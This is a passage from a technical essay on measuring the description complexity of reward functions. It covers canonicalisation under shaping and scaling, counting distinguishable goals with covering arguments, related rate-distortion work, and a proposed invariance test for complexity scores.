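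The effect on complexity scores is easiest to see in the crude code, where each non-zero entry takes 11 bits. The simplest member of the class of "−1 for going left" has four such entries, so the class complexity is 44 bits. At ε = 0.3 the sparse reward can replace it, and the score falls to 11 bits. This is a reasonable simplification if the agent is competent. But the score of the reward for bumping into the wall also falls, from 22 bits to 11, and its replacement is the same sparse reward, so the goal of staying at the wall would have the same description as the goal of leaving.

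In a small environment, one can calculate the worst-case regret of a proposed stand-in directly, without using U. Occupancy measures turn this calculation into a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. The distance is then a quick way to find candidates, and the regret calculation shows which are acceptable.

Approximation doesn't restore the gap in complexity between a goal and a policy. A p-bit planner can compute the best policy for the stand-in, and that policy loses at most Uε of the range under the true reward. Some nearly optimal policy therefore has a description at most p bits longer than the stand-in's.

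### How many goals can one tell apart?

An approximate score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of an arbitrary goal in the same environment. One can estimate the arbitrary goal's score by counting how many goals are more than a small distance apart. Skalse and colleagues provide the geometry but do not count bits, so the count below is a derivation from their results.

Consider an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and no terminal states. A reward is a list of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping accounts for |S| dimensions of this space and S'-redistribution for |S||A|(|S| − 1), and that the two overlap only at the zero reward. Subtracting both leaves

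|S|²|A| − |S| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 1)

dimensions. These correspond to the advantages of the other actions over a reference action in each state. Scaling removes one more dimension, because dividing by the norm puts every non-zero goal on the surface of a ball.

The same formula works with terminal states if |S| counts only the non-terminal states and the potential is 0 at terminal states. The five-state corridor then has 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 dimensions, one for the advantage of going left in each of the states 0 to 3. Accounting for scaling reduces this to three. Counting the exit as an ordinary state with two actions would add a fifth dimension, for a preference between two actions that both keep the agent at the exit.

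The number of bits follows from covering the surface with patches of radius ε. A single stand-in serves only the goals in its own patch. With n dimensions left after scaling, a patch covers a share of the surface roughly proportional to εⁿ, so covering everything takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ stand-ins. By the counting argument, most goals therefore need about

(|S|(|A| − 1) − 1) × log₂(1/ε)

bits. That many bits are also roughly enough, because a program can lay out the patches in a fixed order and name one by its number. The formula omits a term that depends on the dimensions and the norm but not on ε.

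In the five-state corridor, the formula gives 3 × log₂(1/ε), or about 10 bits at ε = 0.1 and 20 bits at ε = 0.01. With L2 norms, we can check the term the formula omits. The surface of the unit ball in four dimensions has a volume of 2π², and a small patch of radius ε has a volume of about 4πε³/3. Covering the surface therefore takes at least 4.7/ε³ patches, which is about 4,700 at ε = 0.1, or 12 bits.

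In the long corridor, the formula gives 1,023 × log₂(1/ε), or about 3,400 bits at ε = 0.1. A lookup table for a policy takes 1,024 bits, so most goals there take more than three times as many bits as the table. The instruction "reach the exit" is thousands of bits shorter than a typical goal.

Counting raw rewards instead would give a larger and less useful number, because five of the eight dimensions in the five-state corridor change only the shaping and the scale. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training an agent to cope with a range of possible rewards. It proves that if the range includes every reward within some distance of a given one, however small, it contains infinitely many shaped copies of that reward. A designer who widens the range may be adding descriptions of the same goal, so one should count goals after canonicalisation.

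### Related work on lossy descriptions

Several papers apply rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of compression with a permitted error, to agents that make decisions. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) applies it to a learning agent's beliefs about the whole Markov decision process, to study how much the agent has to retain. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same framework. Both papers minimise the average information retained while keeping the expected error below a limit.

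*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) measures error as regret, which brings it closer to the approximate class complexity. Its "rate-regret function" is the least information about a situation that an action recommendation must carry to keep the expected regret at most ε. The best recommendation rule chooses each action with a probability that shrinks exponentially with its regret, weighted by how common that action is overall. Apart from that weighting, the rule matches the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent. However, the paper compresses situations into actions, not rewards into shorter rewards.

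Shannon's measure is also an average over a source that could have produced many different messages. If the reward is already certain, there is nothing to transmit, so the rate is zero whether the reward is the sparse one or a random table. Vereshchagin and Vitányi assign a length to each individual object, which is necessary for measuring the complexity of one agent's goal. They also show that the two approaches roughly agree on average.

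In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi replace Kolmogorov complexity with the output length of an ordinary compression program to get a practical estimate. They search for good approximations with a genetic algorithm. To estimate the length of y given side information z, which the sender and receiver share, they compress z followed by y and subtract the compressed length of z alone. Side information helped them remove spelling errors from a text, which was impractical without it.

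One could estimate K(R | E) in the same way, with the description of the environment as the side information. The result is only an upper bound, because a compressor may fail to exploit a regularity that a short program could. De Rooij and Vitányi warn that this bound can be high even for an object whose true complexity is close to zero. For example, a compressor applied to the advantage function of the long corridor might not exploit the fact that nearly every penalty is 0.9 times the next one.

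### What a score should state

A figure such as "this goal takes 40 bits" means little without the choices behind it. Each of the following can change the score:

| Choice | An example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Class | With random penalties in the long corridor, the ordering class needs about 3,072 bits and the optimal-policy class very few |
| Environment | Random slipping chances add about 3,000 bits to the advantage function if the program does not receive them |
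| Discount rate | The reward shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0) favours leaving from state 3 at 0.9 and staying at 0.5 |
| Language | "−1 for every move" takes 88 bits in the crude code and one short line in a program |
| Canonical form and norms | "−1 for going left" is 0.252 or 0.462 from the sparse reward, depending on the reference policy |
| ε | "−1 for going left" falls from 44 bits to 11 in the crude code at ε = 0.3 |

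The discount rate is the easiest to overlook. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to find out later which rate produced a given policy. Even a tiny error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can turn an inferred goal into its opposite, so a score should state the exact values of both.

### A test for the scoring procedure

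Anyone who proposes a complexity score can test it on a reward whose answer they know:

1. Choose a simple reward, such as the sparse one, and calculate its score.
2. Draw a random potential, with 0 at every terminal state, and a random positive multiplier. Apply both to the reward.
3. Give the scoring procedure only the resulting numbers, and calculate the score again.
4. Repeat this with many potentials and multipliers. The score should not move.

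If the score is meant for the ordering class and actions have random outcomes, step 2 should also include a random S'-redistribution. The crude code fails the test on raw rewards because it gives the sparse reward 11 bits and the shaped one 88. Applying the code to a canonical form at a fixed scale solves this in exact arithmetic. But on an ordinary computer, potentials in the thousands leave rounding errors of around 10⁻¹³, so entries that should be zero become strings of meaningless digits. An approximate score can ignore these digits, which an exact score would count.

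Sampling causes larger errors, such as the estimated distance of 0.897 for the robot arm's shaped reward. An ε large enough to accept that reward would be close to 1, and would also accept the zero reward for any goal. Results from Nyanhongo and colleagues for EPIC suggest that missing data can also change the score. A procedure that relies on samples should therefore pass the test with the amount of data it will have in its intended use.

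The test needs a control, because a score that is the same for every reward would also pass. Random penalties from 1 to 8 in the long corridor work well because their complexity is known. At a very small ε, they should raise the score by about 3 bits per state.
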